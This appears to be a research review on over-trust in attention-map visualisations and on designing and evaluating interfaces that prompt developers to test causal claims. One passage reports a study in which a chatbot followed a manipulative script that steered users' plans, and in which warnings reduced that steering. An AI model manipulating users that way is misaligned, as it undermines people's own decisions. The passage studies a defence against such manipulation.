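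The model behind each plot was the same in both conditions. The text may have helped people read the plot correctly, in which case some of the extra trust was justified. Truss and colleagues had no objective test of understanding, so they can't tell whether the trust came from better understanding or from the fluency of the text. Adding a generated summary to an attention map could also raise trust without improving understanding, especially if the summary presents attention weights as the reasons for the model's output.

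People's ratings of their own understanding can also differ from their test results. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared a tool for activation patching with Transformer Explainer, which displays the parts of GPT-2, including its attention heads, in a study of 61 people without a background in AI. Users of the patching tool rated their ability to explain how language models work at 3.45 out of 5 and answered 57% of the test questions correctly. Users of Transformer Explainer rated themselves at 3.30 and answered 67% correctly. Neither difference was statistically clear, so the study doesn't show that either tool made people overconfident, but it does show that self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test, even when people can run interventions themselves.

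Participants in both groups also rated their agreement that they could explain why a language model gave one response rather than another. This is almost exactly the belief that matters for over-trust in attention maps. Agreement rose for more people in the group using the patching tool than in the other group, but the comparison was inconclusive. Lincroft and colleagues did not test the belief by asking participants to explain a particular response and checking their answers.

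### How far these groups can stand in for developers

A search of arXiv papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study in which developers read a large language model's attention maps and then judged what had caused its output, though one may exist outside that archive. The nearest work with professional developers is *Follow-up Attention* (Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues, 2022), which tracked the eyes of 25 developers while they answered questions about code, then compared where they looked with the attention weights of three language models. This comparison is about how people and models process code, so it provides no evidence of how people interpret attention maps.

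Each of the five main studies matches part of the developer's situation:

| Study | Participants | What they saw | Evidence on causal belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruthi and colleagues | 3 graduate students | Attention in a recurrent text classifier | Direct, but the truth was known only for the model overall |
| Kaur and colleagues | 11 data scientists, then 197 more | Plots for tabular data | Indirect, through planted faults and false plots |
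| Kou and colleagues | 22 computer science students | Highlights for a code model | Ratings with no correct answer |
| Carvallo and colleagues | 5 medical experts | Attention in a transformer classifier | None |
| Akula and Zhu | 180 psychology students | Saliency maps for an image classifier | None |

The data scientists are the best substitute for direct evidence on how professionals use attention maps. Like developers with an attention map, they had to assess a model and had a plausible plot from a well-known tool. They failed to question the plots, so technical training alone is unlikely to prevent over-trust. The difference in format limits what else we can infer. People may draw causal conclusions more quickly or more slowly from a plot of age against income than from a grid of tokens, and the research on charts and highlighted text doesn't settle which.

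Results from lay people are harder to apply to experts, because expertise can change whether people trust a model too much or too little, as well as by how much. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) studied models that first predict concepts a person can recognise and then use them to reach an answer. Experts who could not correct the concepts agreed with the model 81% of the time, although it was right only about 70% of the time, so they must have accepted more than a third of its errors. Experts who could correct the concepts agreed with its original answers 66% of the time. Lay people who could not make corrections agreed with the model less often than it was right, and being able to make corrections increased their agreement.

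The same group of people can both over-trust and under-trust explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports over-trust in about a third of the relevant cases and under-trust in about half. Among people with no experience of AI, text explanations produced as much over-trust as warranted trust, but experienced people did no better than participants overall. A developer's error rate can't be estimated by lowering the rate from a lay study to allow for expertise.

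Developers also differ from all these participants, and could over-trust attention either less or more than they did. They might over-trust it less because someone debugging a wrong answer already has a reason to doubt the model and can edit the prompt and run it again, while the students in the study by Pruthi and colleagues had only the highlights. But developers might over-trust it more because, unlike the students, they can browse the heads for a map that confirms their suspicions.

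## Designing a visualisation that prompts users to test what they see

Developers can test whether a bright cell in an attention map affects the output by changing something and running the model again. An ordinary map has no control for this and doesn't show that the test hasn't been done. Since 2017, researchers have built interfaces that let users change attention and watch the output. Studies of charts and AI advice suggest what might get people to use such controls and interpret the results correctly, but none of these studies used attention maps, so the six design choices below have indirect support at best.

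### Tools that let users intervene

Three early tools work with models that predate the transformer. *Interactive Visualization and Manipulation of Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Lee, Shin and Kim, 2017) and *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) cover translation, and *NLIZE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) covers natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *VisQA* (Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues, 2021) covers transformers that answer questions about images. TokenScope and PatchLens, both from 2026, work with current kinds of language model.

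| Tool | What users can change | What they see afterwards | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Attention weights and the tree of candidate translations | The updated tree and translation | Worked examples |
| Seq2Seq-Vis | Source words, translated words and attention weights | The new translation | Use cases |
| NLIZE | The sentences, the attention or the prediction | Changes in the rest of the model | Worked examples |
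| VisQA | The question, and which heads are active | The new answer and attention maps | Experts analysed the model's decisions |
| TokenScope | A token in the generated code | The regenerated remainder | No known test of causal judgements |
| PatchLens | Internal values, swapped between prompts | The effect on the output | 61 people, with no clear advantage over Transformer Explainer |

Most of these evaluations show what a skilled person can discover with the tool, but don't compare users' causal judgements with and without the controls. The tools also leave users to choose what to compare. Someone who raises an attention weight and gets a different translation learns that the output depends on how that row distributes its attention, but an equally large change elsewhere might have changed the translation too.

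Optional controls help only the people who use them, and some participants in the study by Kale and colleagues never clicked. The default view therefore matters a good deal.

### What the map shows before a test

The caption is the easiest thing to change. It can describe the computation, as in "This head read mainly from the retrieved review", without claiming an effect that nobody has measured, as in "The model wrote this because of the retrieved review". Pruthi and colleagues presented highlights to their students as reasons and tried no other wording, so we can't tell how much a more careful caption would have helped.

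A caption such as "Read from: retrieved review. Effect on the answer: untested" may not help much, because many people in the study by Xiong and colleagues drew causal conclusions from data that the instructions described as a survey. But the caption at least avoids presenting the link as causal, and its second half shows users that the effect on the answer still needs to be tested.

Attention sinks belong in a separate column with their own colour scale. On a shared scale, a sink that takes 0.70 of a row's attention makes weights of 0.20 and 0.10 both look pale. Hiding the sink and rescaling the rest exaggerates the other weights, so 0.20 becomes 0.67 and looks like strong attention. It seems better to keep the original numbers and print "0.70 on the first token" beside the row.

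The drawback of separating sinks is that each model needs its own sink detector. The tool should also show the length of each sink's value vector, because some sinks, such as those in Gemma-4, contribute a lot. No study has tested whether separating sinks changes what people conclude from a map.

The tool could print a second number beside each weight to show what the weight doesn't measure. For a single cell, this can be the contribution to the score, calculated from the run that produced the map. For a whole document, it can be the effect that a calibrated method such as AT2 predicts. Measuring an effect takes extra runs, so the tool has to wait until the user picks something to measure. Predicted and measured effects should look different, perhaps as hollow and filled bars, so that users don't mistake a prediction for a measurement.

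The nearest evidence for this choice comes from ordinary data analysis. In *Beyond Correlation*, Wang, Borland and Gotz (2024) gave 20 people an artificial health dataset and asked them to pick up to five variables most likely to raise the risk of death. The researchers had generated the data from a causal graph, so they knew the right answers. The interface ranked the variables by a score labelled "Relevance", which measured correlation for half the participants and, for the other half, how much the outcome differed between otherwise similar cases.

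Suppose the question is whether coffee affects students' grades. The second score compares coffee drinkers with non-drinkers who resemble them in other respects, and then with the remaining non-drinkers:

score = ½(Dₛ + √(Dₛ · Dᵣ))

Here Dₛ is the dissimilarity between coffee drinkers and similar non-drinkers, from 0 to 1, and Dᵣ is the dissimilarity between coffee drinkers and the remaining non-drinkers. If Dₛ is 0.1 and Dᵣ is 0.9, the score is ½(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.2. The large Dᵣ adds little to the score because something other than coffee probably explains it. A correlation would compare coffee drinkers with all non-drinkers as one group, and could suggest that coffee matters.

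Participants with this score identified on average 1.4 more of the five causes than those with the correlation score. They took about the same time and were no more confident. However, the interface sorted the list, so participants could do better just by picking the first five variables. The study therefore shows that people give better answers when they are given a better score, but not that they reason better about causes. Better answers might be enough for debugging, provided the score is right.

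### Showing the comparison run

A tool can also display the comparison itself. Wang, Borland and Gotz (2024) tested this with static charts in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Visualization to Support Visual Causal Inference*. In their example, a chart shows that students who ate lunch after a test had low scores, which might suggest that hunger was the cause. A counterfactual chart adds otherwise similar students who ate before the test. If those students also had low scores, hunger becomes a less likely explanation.

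The study had 32 participants and used real datasets on topics such as credit cards and income. Each participant saw three kinds of display. One showed only the group of interest, another added everyone else as a second group, and the third, the counterfactual display, split everyone else into similar and dissimilar cases. With each display, participants described a chart, predicted how one variable would change if another did, and made a broader prediction, such as how the data would look if people's marital status changed to divorced. Ten minutes after the main tasks, they listed the charts they remembered.

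Descriptions were almost always correct with all three displays. For the simple predictions, accuracy did not differ significantly between displays. Participants did better with the counterfactual display than with the group of interest alone (p = 0.01), but the researchers made that comparison only after the overall test had found no significant difference. For the broader predictions, the overall difference was significant (p = 0.001), and the counterfactual display had the highest average accuracy. The display accounted for about 12% of the variation, but the paper reports accuracy only in box plots and significance tests, without average percentages, so the practical size of the gain is unclear.

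The counterfactual display was also much slower to use:

| Display | Simple prediction | Broader prediction | Datasets recalled per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of interest | 72 seconds | 131 seconds | 0.38 |
| Group of interest and everyone else | 117 seconds | 170 seconds | 0.69 |
| Group of interest, similar cases and dissimilar cases | 155 seconds | 232 seconds | 1.78 |

(The test statistic for recall must contain a misprint, since an F of 1.12 does not go with a p-value below 0.0001.)

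Wang and colleagues marked the simple predictions against the last 5% of each dataset, which they had hidden. But those rows were more observations of the same kind. Nobody had raised a person's credit limit to see what would happen, so a participant could be marked right for extending a correlation. The study is better evidence that these charts help people predict data than that they help people identify causes. *Beyond Correlation* avoids this problem by using a known causal graph, but it tests a score rather than the charts.

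Participants were most confident on average with the counterfactual display, though some said that the extra information could "muddy the waters". In an earlier study of *CoFact*, an interactive tool that uses the same kind of comparison, users became more confident about strong relationships and less confident about weak ones, which is a more useful pattern.

An attention tool could show the original output next to the outputs from the changed run and the control run. This comparison would be cleaner than any the charts could offer, because a developer can rerun the same prompt and hold everything else fixed. As Borland and colleagues point out, an analyst with a dataset can usually find only highly similar cases, because many factors go unrecorded. Nobody has tested whether such a display would help users of attention maps draw better conclusions, and the response times above suggest that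 it would slow them down.

### Asking for a prediction first

The tool could hide the result until the user has predicted whether the answer will become more probable, less probable or neither. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick judgement and makes people think before they continue.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 online participants. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one of similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations and identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. One design showed the suggestion only on request, another made participants decide before seeing it and then let them revise, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. The comparison group saw the suggestion and explanation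 immediately, in some cases with a note about the AI's confidence.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
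| "The system was complex" (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but participants still did far worse than people without AI on the questions the AI got wrong. Accuracy over all questions hardly changed. When both the removed ingredient and the replacement had to match the AI's suggestion to count as over-reliance, the difference (30% against 26%) was no longer significant. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the study gives no particular reason to prefer deciding first over waiting.

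In this experiment, participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system were not significant. These results only partly support the usual summary, that people dislike the designs that help them. The better evidence for a trade-off is that participants who liked or trusted a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. But people who trust a system will tend to follow it, so this correlation doesn't show that effective designs have to be unpleasant.

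Buçinca and colleagues also used a questionnaire to measure participants' "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing increased the share who removed the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. The gap was larger for the complete decision, where the share rose from 2% to 11% among high scorers but only from 3% to 6% among low scorers, a non-significant increase. On difficult questions, a forcing design in a debugging tool might therefore help most when the user already enjoys effortful thinking.

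Later studies have produced mixed results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested partial explanations, which people had to complete themselves. These reduced over-reliance in experiments with 264 people finding shortest paths and 210 people correcting text.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, some with a planted error. Some reviewers answered a prompt about the assumptions behind a step in the plan, and others answered a prompt about what would happen if a key step changed. The "what if" group missed significantly more errors than the assumptions group, though neither group differed significantly from people who saw no prompt.

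Even that result is uncertain. The original comparison ranked the assumptions prompt first for accuracy, but when Ghosh and colleagues allowed for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback with that prompt were less than half those with no prompt. This evidence is not a sound basis for choosing between the two prompts. With the "what if" prompt, people also had to imagine the alternative, whereas an attention tool could run it on the model.

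A warning that users can dismiss may work as well as one that requires a written reply. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that followed a manipulative script. Without help, participants went along with 71.7% of its steering. A well-timed warning that they could dismiss lowered this to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written reply, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. With 30 people per group, the experiment can't rule out a small benefit or harm from the written reply, but it doesn't support adding one.

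This suggests that an attention tool should let users enter a prediction with one click rather than in a text box. It also seems sensible to ask for the prediction only when the user is about to record a causal claim, not each time the pointer passes over a cell. Both suggestions are inferences from other tasks, since the participants in these experiments judged an AI's advice, whereas a developer would predict the outcome of an intervention.

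### A one-click test and a mark on each claim

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the effort of the alternatives. If checking becomes much easier, over-reliance should fall even without a forcing function. Running code to mask a link takes far more effort than believing a heatmap, so a button beside the cell that masks the link might lead more users to check. The argument supports making tests easy in general, but nobody has tried this with attention maps.

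The button should run a control at the same time. An obvious control is another link in the same row with the same attention weight, but none can exist if the chosen weight is above 0.5, because the other weights in the row then add up to less than 0.5. The tool could instead adapt the method Kousar and Zia used for whole blocks, subtracting the link's contribution in one run and, in another, a vector of the same length with its entries shuffled. For a claim about text, the control could be an equally long edit to a neighbouring sentence.

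Finally, the tool can keep a visible record of each claim's status. Every claim starts as "untested" and becomes "supported", "contradicted" or, if neither the edit nor the control has an effect, "inconclusive". The label should be attached to a written claim, not the cell, because one cell can suggest several claims. It should no longer apply if the prompt or the model changes.

| Design choice | Main cost | Nearest evidence | Tested on attention maps? |
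|---|---|---|---|
| "Read from" caption | Space on the screen | Students followed highlights that the instructions presented as reasons | No |
| Sinks shown separately | A detector for each model | Darker words change how people read other words | No |
| Effect beside the weight | Calibration or extra runs | Better scores led to better causal choices | No |
| Prediction before the result | Time and annoyance | Mixed results from AI advice | No |
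| One-click test with a control | At least two extra runs | An argument about the effort of checking | No |
| Mark on each claim | Storage and upkeep | None | No |

### From a bright cell to a tested claim

The code-review example, with invented numbers, shows how the choices could work together on one screen. A model has recommended a null check, and the developer opens the map for the word "null" in its answer. In head 7 of layer 18, the first token receives 0.46 of the attention and is shown in a separate column. The brightest remaining cell represents a retrieved recommendation to add a null check, which receives 0.31. The caption says "Read from: retrieved review. Effect on the answer: untested", and a hollow bar shows the expected drop in the answer's probability if the recommendation is removed.

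When the developer clicks on the cell, the tool offers two claims:

1. The recommendation influenced the answer.
2. This link carried the influence.

The developer chooses the first. The tool suggests five replacements, which are unrelated recommendations of the same length, and five controls, which are edits to another sentence in the review. The developer must predict the result before starting the test, and predicts that the replacements will lower the probability of "null check" more than the controls will.

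The original log-probability is −0.20 (a probability of 82%). It falls to −1.30 (27%) on average with the replacements and to −0.25 (78%) with the controls. The three outputs appear side by side, and the first claim now reads "Supported in this prompt, compared with five replacements".

The developer then tests the second claim. Subtracting the link's contribution gives −0.22, and the shuffled control gives −0.21. Neither change had much effect, so the tool marks the claim as inconclusive and suggests blocking attention from the answer to the recommendation in all heads of layers 14 to 20. This gives −0.95, while blocking the same number of links to the control sentence gives −0.24. The bright cell led the developer to the right sentence in the prompt, and attention in those layers seems to carry much of its influence, but the developer has no evidence that head 7 does.

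### Cost, friction and false assurance

The number of runs needed depends on what the developer tests. If the tool stored the original run, testing one change and one control takes two more runs, and the first test above took ten. Each run takes less compute than generating a new answer, because the model only has to score the existing one. This is probably practical for a team that debugs a few failures a day. Showing measured effects for every document in every answer would take many more runs, so a calibrated prediction makes more sense there.

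Adding friction is harder to justify with the present evidence. A developer who is looking for a misspelt variable name or checking which document the model retrieved may not need a causal claim, and a prediction step would then only get in the way. If the tool asks for predictions too often, people may learn to click any answer to get past the step, making the recorded predictions much less meaningful.

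A weak test could be worse than no test, because it can lead the tool to label a false interpretation "supported". Making tests easy to run also encourages users to try one attention link after another until one passes by chance. The tool can adjust the passing threshold for the number of tests run, or require a second test on new prompts before it labels a general claim "supported".

The type of intervention can also mislead users. Masking an attention sink redistributes its attention to other tokens, so subtracting the sink's contribution is a better default for testing claims about information. The label also needs to include the comparison, because users may read too much into "supported" alone.

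### Why written guidance is unlikely to be enough

An organisation could try to get these features by giving its developers rules for explanations. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested how developers respond to such rules. Their 194 participants were students on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning, and most had some experience as data scientists. Each spent about eight hours designing explanations for a device that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The explanations were for nurses and patients.

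*The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (2025) also describes the first experiment, in which 124 students each received one of six versions of a policy. Each version was either short or detailed, and stated one of two purposes or none. These differences had little effect. Students often ignored the policy's requirements, and some claimed to have complied when they plainly had not.

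In the second experiment, 70 students from a later semester had to follow the detailed policy to get a good grade. Compliance rose on most requirements, but only 47.1% explained how to report misuse or harm and 20% reported which personal data the device used. Of the explanations for individual patients, 88% required knowledge of machine learning in the first experiment and 86% in the second. Enforcement significantly reduced only one of the four main problems, a failure to consider how people would use the device.

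The students were not professional developers, and the researchers themselves judged the explanations without testing them on nurses or patients. The two experiments also took place in different semesters, so other differences could have affected the comparison. Still, the results give little reason to expect a guideline such as "do not present attention as causation" to change many interfaces.

The students did readily use prepackaged software. In the first experiment, 98% of the individual explanations highlighted parts of the image, mostly with standard libraries and often without guidance on how to interpret the highlights. A plotting library that prints "effect untested" by default and runs a control with every test might therefore reach more developers than a policy would. But Nahar and colleagues did not test defaults, and their students' habit of complying superficially could carry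 over to a required test, especially if any result clears the warning.

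## Measuring whether the design improves users' causal judgements

A tool can get people to run tests without improving their causal judgements, either because it displays wrong numbers or because users misread correct ones. An evaluation therefore has to compare the displayed numbers with measured effects, and then users' conclusions with the truth.

### Checking the display against interventions

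A team can check the display by intervening on a sample of what it shows, using prompts that played no part in building it, and correlating the displayed values with the measured effects. The linear datamodeling score does this for whole documents. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, did it for attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly a model's internal features affect one another. The features come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that re-express a model's hidden vectors as combinations of a few active features, many with a recognisable meaning. Each edge in the graph links two features, with a weight calculated from gradients. These edges are not attention weights, so the study provides a method for checking an attention map but no evidence that one would pass.

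Der and colleagues used 300 held-out conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, 100 each of two, four and six turns. They built three graphs per conversation, one for each type of SAE, and tested the 40 highest-weighted edges between layers in each graph, for a total of 36,000 interventions. Each intervention added a vector of length 1 along the source feature's direction throughout a turn and recorded the change in the target feature.

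Edge weights agreed substantially with the measured effects for all three types of SAE. The rank correlation, which measures whether larger weights go with larger effects, was highest for SAEs trained on single tokens. The linear correlation, which measures whether effects grow in proportion to weights, was highest for a nested type trained on both tokens and whole turns. SAEs trained only on averages over a turn had weaker correlations. Agreement fell as conversations got longer. The direction of the effect matched the sign of the edge about 100% of the time on average, and at least 95% in every graph.

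Because Der and colleagues tested only the strongest edges, they could find edges that overstated an effect, but not large effects that the graph had missed. A check of an attention map should also include dark cells, though this will probably lower the correlation between attention and measured effects. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), attribution scores tracked ablation effects less well when the comparison covered every token, probably because most tokens had low scores, where noise mattered more. It is therefore better to report bright and dark cells separately, along with the share of large effects that came from dark cells.

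The intervention should also match the displayed quantity. In the study by Der and colleagues, an edge weight depends on how active the source feature is, but every intervention was the same size. If two features have the same effect per unit of activation, but one has an activation of 1 and the other 10, their edge weights differ tenfold while their measured effects are equal. Some of the disagreement between the edge weights and the measured effects may therefore come from the test rather than the graph. To check a cell's contribution in an attention tool, the team should subtract exactly that contribution. If the tool averages attention over a whole image region, as Kang and colleagues do, the test should hide the whole region.

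Finally, a study should measure the outcome that users make claims about. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tested whether a graph that predicted internal feature values more accurately also predicted the model's behaviour better. On a subject–verb agreement task, the new graph's average error in predicting the change in a logit difference was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph. The success criterion, set in advance, was an error less than 0.80 times the standard graph's, but the new graph's error was about 1.95 times as large. A rule for excluding very small effects, also set in advance, removed almost half of the 9,600 interventions. Without such rules, a team could try several cut-offs and keep the one that makes its display look best. The result covers one task and one pair of SAEs.

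### Building test readings with known answers

For the user study, researchers need causal claims that they know to be true or false but participants don't. Each item could show a prompt, the model's answer and a claim such as "Replacing this sentence will lower the answer's probability more than replacing the control sentence will." The researchers test several replacements for each sentence beforehand. They keep only items where the effect is either clear or clearly too small to matter, because on borderline items they could score their own measurement error as a participant's mistake.

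Claims about attention heads need extra care because it is easy to ablate a head incorrectly. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes one such programming error, zeroing part of the attention module's output after the output matrix has mixed the heads together. Effects measured this way correlated at only 0.057 with those from a correct ablation, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. An answer key based on the incorrect method would mark many users' correct answers as wrong.

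With the correct method, the ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on two separate sets of prompts (a correlation of 0.974). The top five heads also had a larger average effect than random heads and heads matched by layer. But their effects were not reliably specific to the task, so the answer key could show only that a head influenced these answers, not that it specialises in the task.

The test should include some items for which the map is a good guide and others for which it is a bad one. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) used equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions of each class, so that participants couldn't succeed by always guessing the true label. An attention study can similarly choose bright cells so that half have an effect and half do not. A smaller set of dark cells, also split evenly, would show how often users overlook an influence because the map doesn't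 highlight it.

The study then compares three randomly assigned groups, who see no map, a plain map, or a map with prompts to test. All three groups need to be able to edit the input and run interventions. If only the third group could, its better score might come from that ability and not the prompts. The group without a map is needed to check whether a plain map makes people's judgements worse than reading the text alone.

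If the button runs the same test that the researchers used for the answer key, anyone who clicks it sees the answer. The study would then still measure whether people choose to test, but not whether they can interpret a result. It should therefore include some items where the first test is misleading, for instance because two documents contain the same fact.

For every reading, the researchers record whether the user accepts or rejects it, how confident they are, which tests they ran and how long they took.

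### An example with 20 readings

Suppose a user judges 20 readings of bright cells, ten of them true. The numbers below are invented.

| User | True readings accepted | False readings accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain map | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Map with prompts | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 20 (50%) |
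| Accepts everything | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 20 (50%) |

With the plain map, the user accepts nine true readings and rejects three false ones. The prompts reduce false acceptances from seven to two, but raise false rejections from one to two. That is an improvement unless missing a real cause is much worse than pursuing a false one.

The user accepts 16 readings with the plain map and ten with the prompts, so measured trust would fall. It would fall just as far if the user merely became more suspicious and accepted six true and four false readings, but that user would still be right only 60% of the time. Lower trust is therefore not a success in itself, and a user who rejects every reading is right less often than one with the plain map.

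Subtracting the rate at which users accept false causal claims from the rate at which they accept true ones distinguishes better judgement from greater caution. The difference is 0.2 for the plain map (0.9 − 0.7), 0.6 for the map with prompts and 0.2 for the merely suspicious user. It is zero for anyone who always gives the same answer.

The percentage of correct judgements also depends on how many readings are true. In real debugging, perhaps only ten bright cells in 100 reflect a real influence. At the same acceptance rates, the plain map would give 36% correct judgements and the prompts 80%, while rejecting everything would give 90%. A study should therefore report the two acceptance rates separately, so that a team can apply them to its own mix of cases.

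If users of the plain map are 85% confident on average but right only 60% of the time, they are overconfident by 25 points. Useful prompts should lower users' confidence in false readings more than in true ones.

Even real results from one user would prove little. The difference between 60% and 80% on two sets of 20 readings has a standard error of about 14 points. More readings help, but they aren't fully independent, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other and some items are hard for everyone. *Evaluating Explainable AI* accounted for both problems by repeatedly resampling participants and items.

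### Why ratings can't replace these measures

People can prefer a design that leads them to worse decisions, so developers' judgements need to be tested, even though it would be far easier to ask which design they prefer. In an experiment in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), 65 people judged the fat content of meals with recommendations from a simulated AI. Some explanations listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and others showed pictures of similar meals.

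| | Ingredient lists | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who trusted this version more | 65% | 35% |
| Participants who preferred this version | 63% | 37% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

The small difference when the AI was right was not significant. Choosing by popularity would therefore have selected the version that made people worse at catching errors.

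*Evaluating Explainable AI* also tested whether ratings of explanations predicted accuracy, using 32 undergraduates who had studied computer science or statistics. In the task closest to judging an intervention, students saw an input, the model's prediction and a changed version of the input, then said what the model would predict for the changed version. They also rated from 1 to 7 whether the explanation showed why the model had made its prediction. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income data. The ratings did not reliably predict who would answer correctly, though a weak link is possible.

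In *Selective Explanations* (2023), tailoring explanations to users' own input raised perceived usefulness and understanding but had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.09) or over-reliance (p = 0.06), though the study can't rule out an effect on either. Ratings can also fall when performance improves. In the ingredient-swapping experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing designs lowered trust from 3.89 to 3.56 out of 5 among people who enjoy effortful thinking, although this group improved most at detecting the AI's errors.

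Ratings and performance sometimes agree. In the fat-content experiment, people who saw explanations trusted the AI more than those who saw only its recommendations, and they also answered more questions correctly (74% versus 68%). Ratings are worth collecting because developers may abandon a tool they dislike, but ratings can't show whether users draw correct causal conclusions.

The choice of task can also be misleading. When Buçinca and colleagues asked another 183 people to predict the AI's decision instead of making their own, most preferred the pictures of similar meals, and accuracy was 64% with both kinds of explanation. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but they may not do so when making their own. Asking "Did this sentence influence the answer?" has the same drawback, because it directs attention to the causal question. The study should therefore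 also include an ordinary debugging task, in which participants try to fix a wrong answer and researchers examine which causes the participants act on.

### Working developers and repeated use

People who debug language-model applications at work would be suitable participants, but their time is expensive. Buçinca and colleagues chose a task about meals partly because experts such as judges and clinicians are hard to recruit. A short screening test can confirm that participants know how to read a heatmap and what an ablation does. Paying participants by the hour is better than paying a fixed fee per reading, which would reward them for skipping tests.

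*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used in place of human participants can predict another model's behaviour without using the explanation they are given. In that case, their accuracy would reveal little about the display and even less about how people read it.

With few developers available, a team may want each of them to try every design. But someone who has just used the prompts may keep testing after going back to the plain map. The team can start everyone on the plain map, then randomly switch half of them to the version with prompts. The other half keep the plain map, and their results show how much people improve through practice alone.

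Participants should also work in silence while researchers measure performance. When 11 people thought aloud during the fat-content task, their preferences resembled those of people who had predicted the AI's decisions. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that speaking made them think harder about the explanations. The group was too small to confirm this, but interviewing participants after the task avoids the possible effect.

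A single session can't show whether the benefit lasts. The ingredient-swapping experiment took 15 minutes on average, but a developer might see the same prompt every day for months and learn to click past it. The team could repeat the study with new readings after a week and again after two months. Both the number of tests users run and their accuracy have to hold up, because users could keep running tests without reading the results.

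The last measurement removes the prompts but keeps the test button. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) gives a reason to expect more reliance once the prompts are gone. Participants who had to write their own response before seeing the AI's relied on the AI more when that step was absent. The paper suggests that they were compensating for the extra effort, since they had found the step too demanding. It recommends such steps only when the AI does not display high confidence. The task was writing, so the result may not carry over to debugging.

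This measurement compares developers who used to have prompts with developers who never had them. If the previously prompted developers now run more tests and judge readings more accurately, they have probably learned a habit they can take to other tools. If the groups don't differ, the prompts help only while they are on the screen, and the tool should keep them. If the previously prompted developers run fewer tests, the prompts have made their unassisted work worse.
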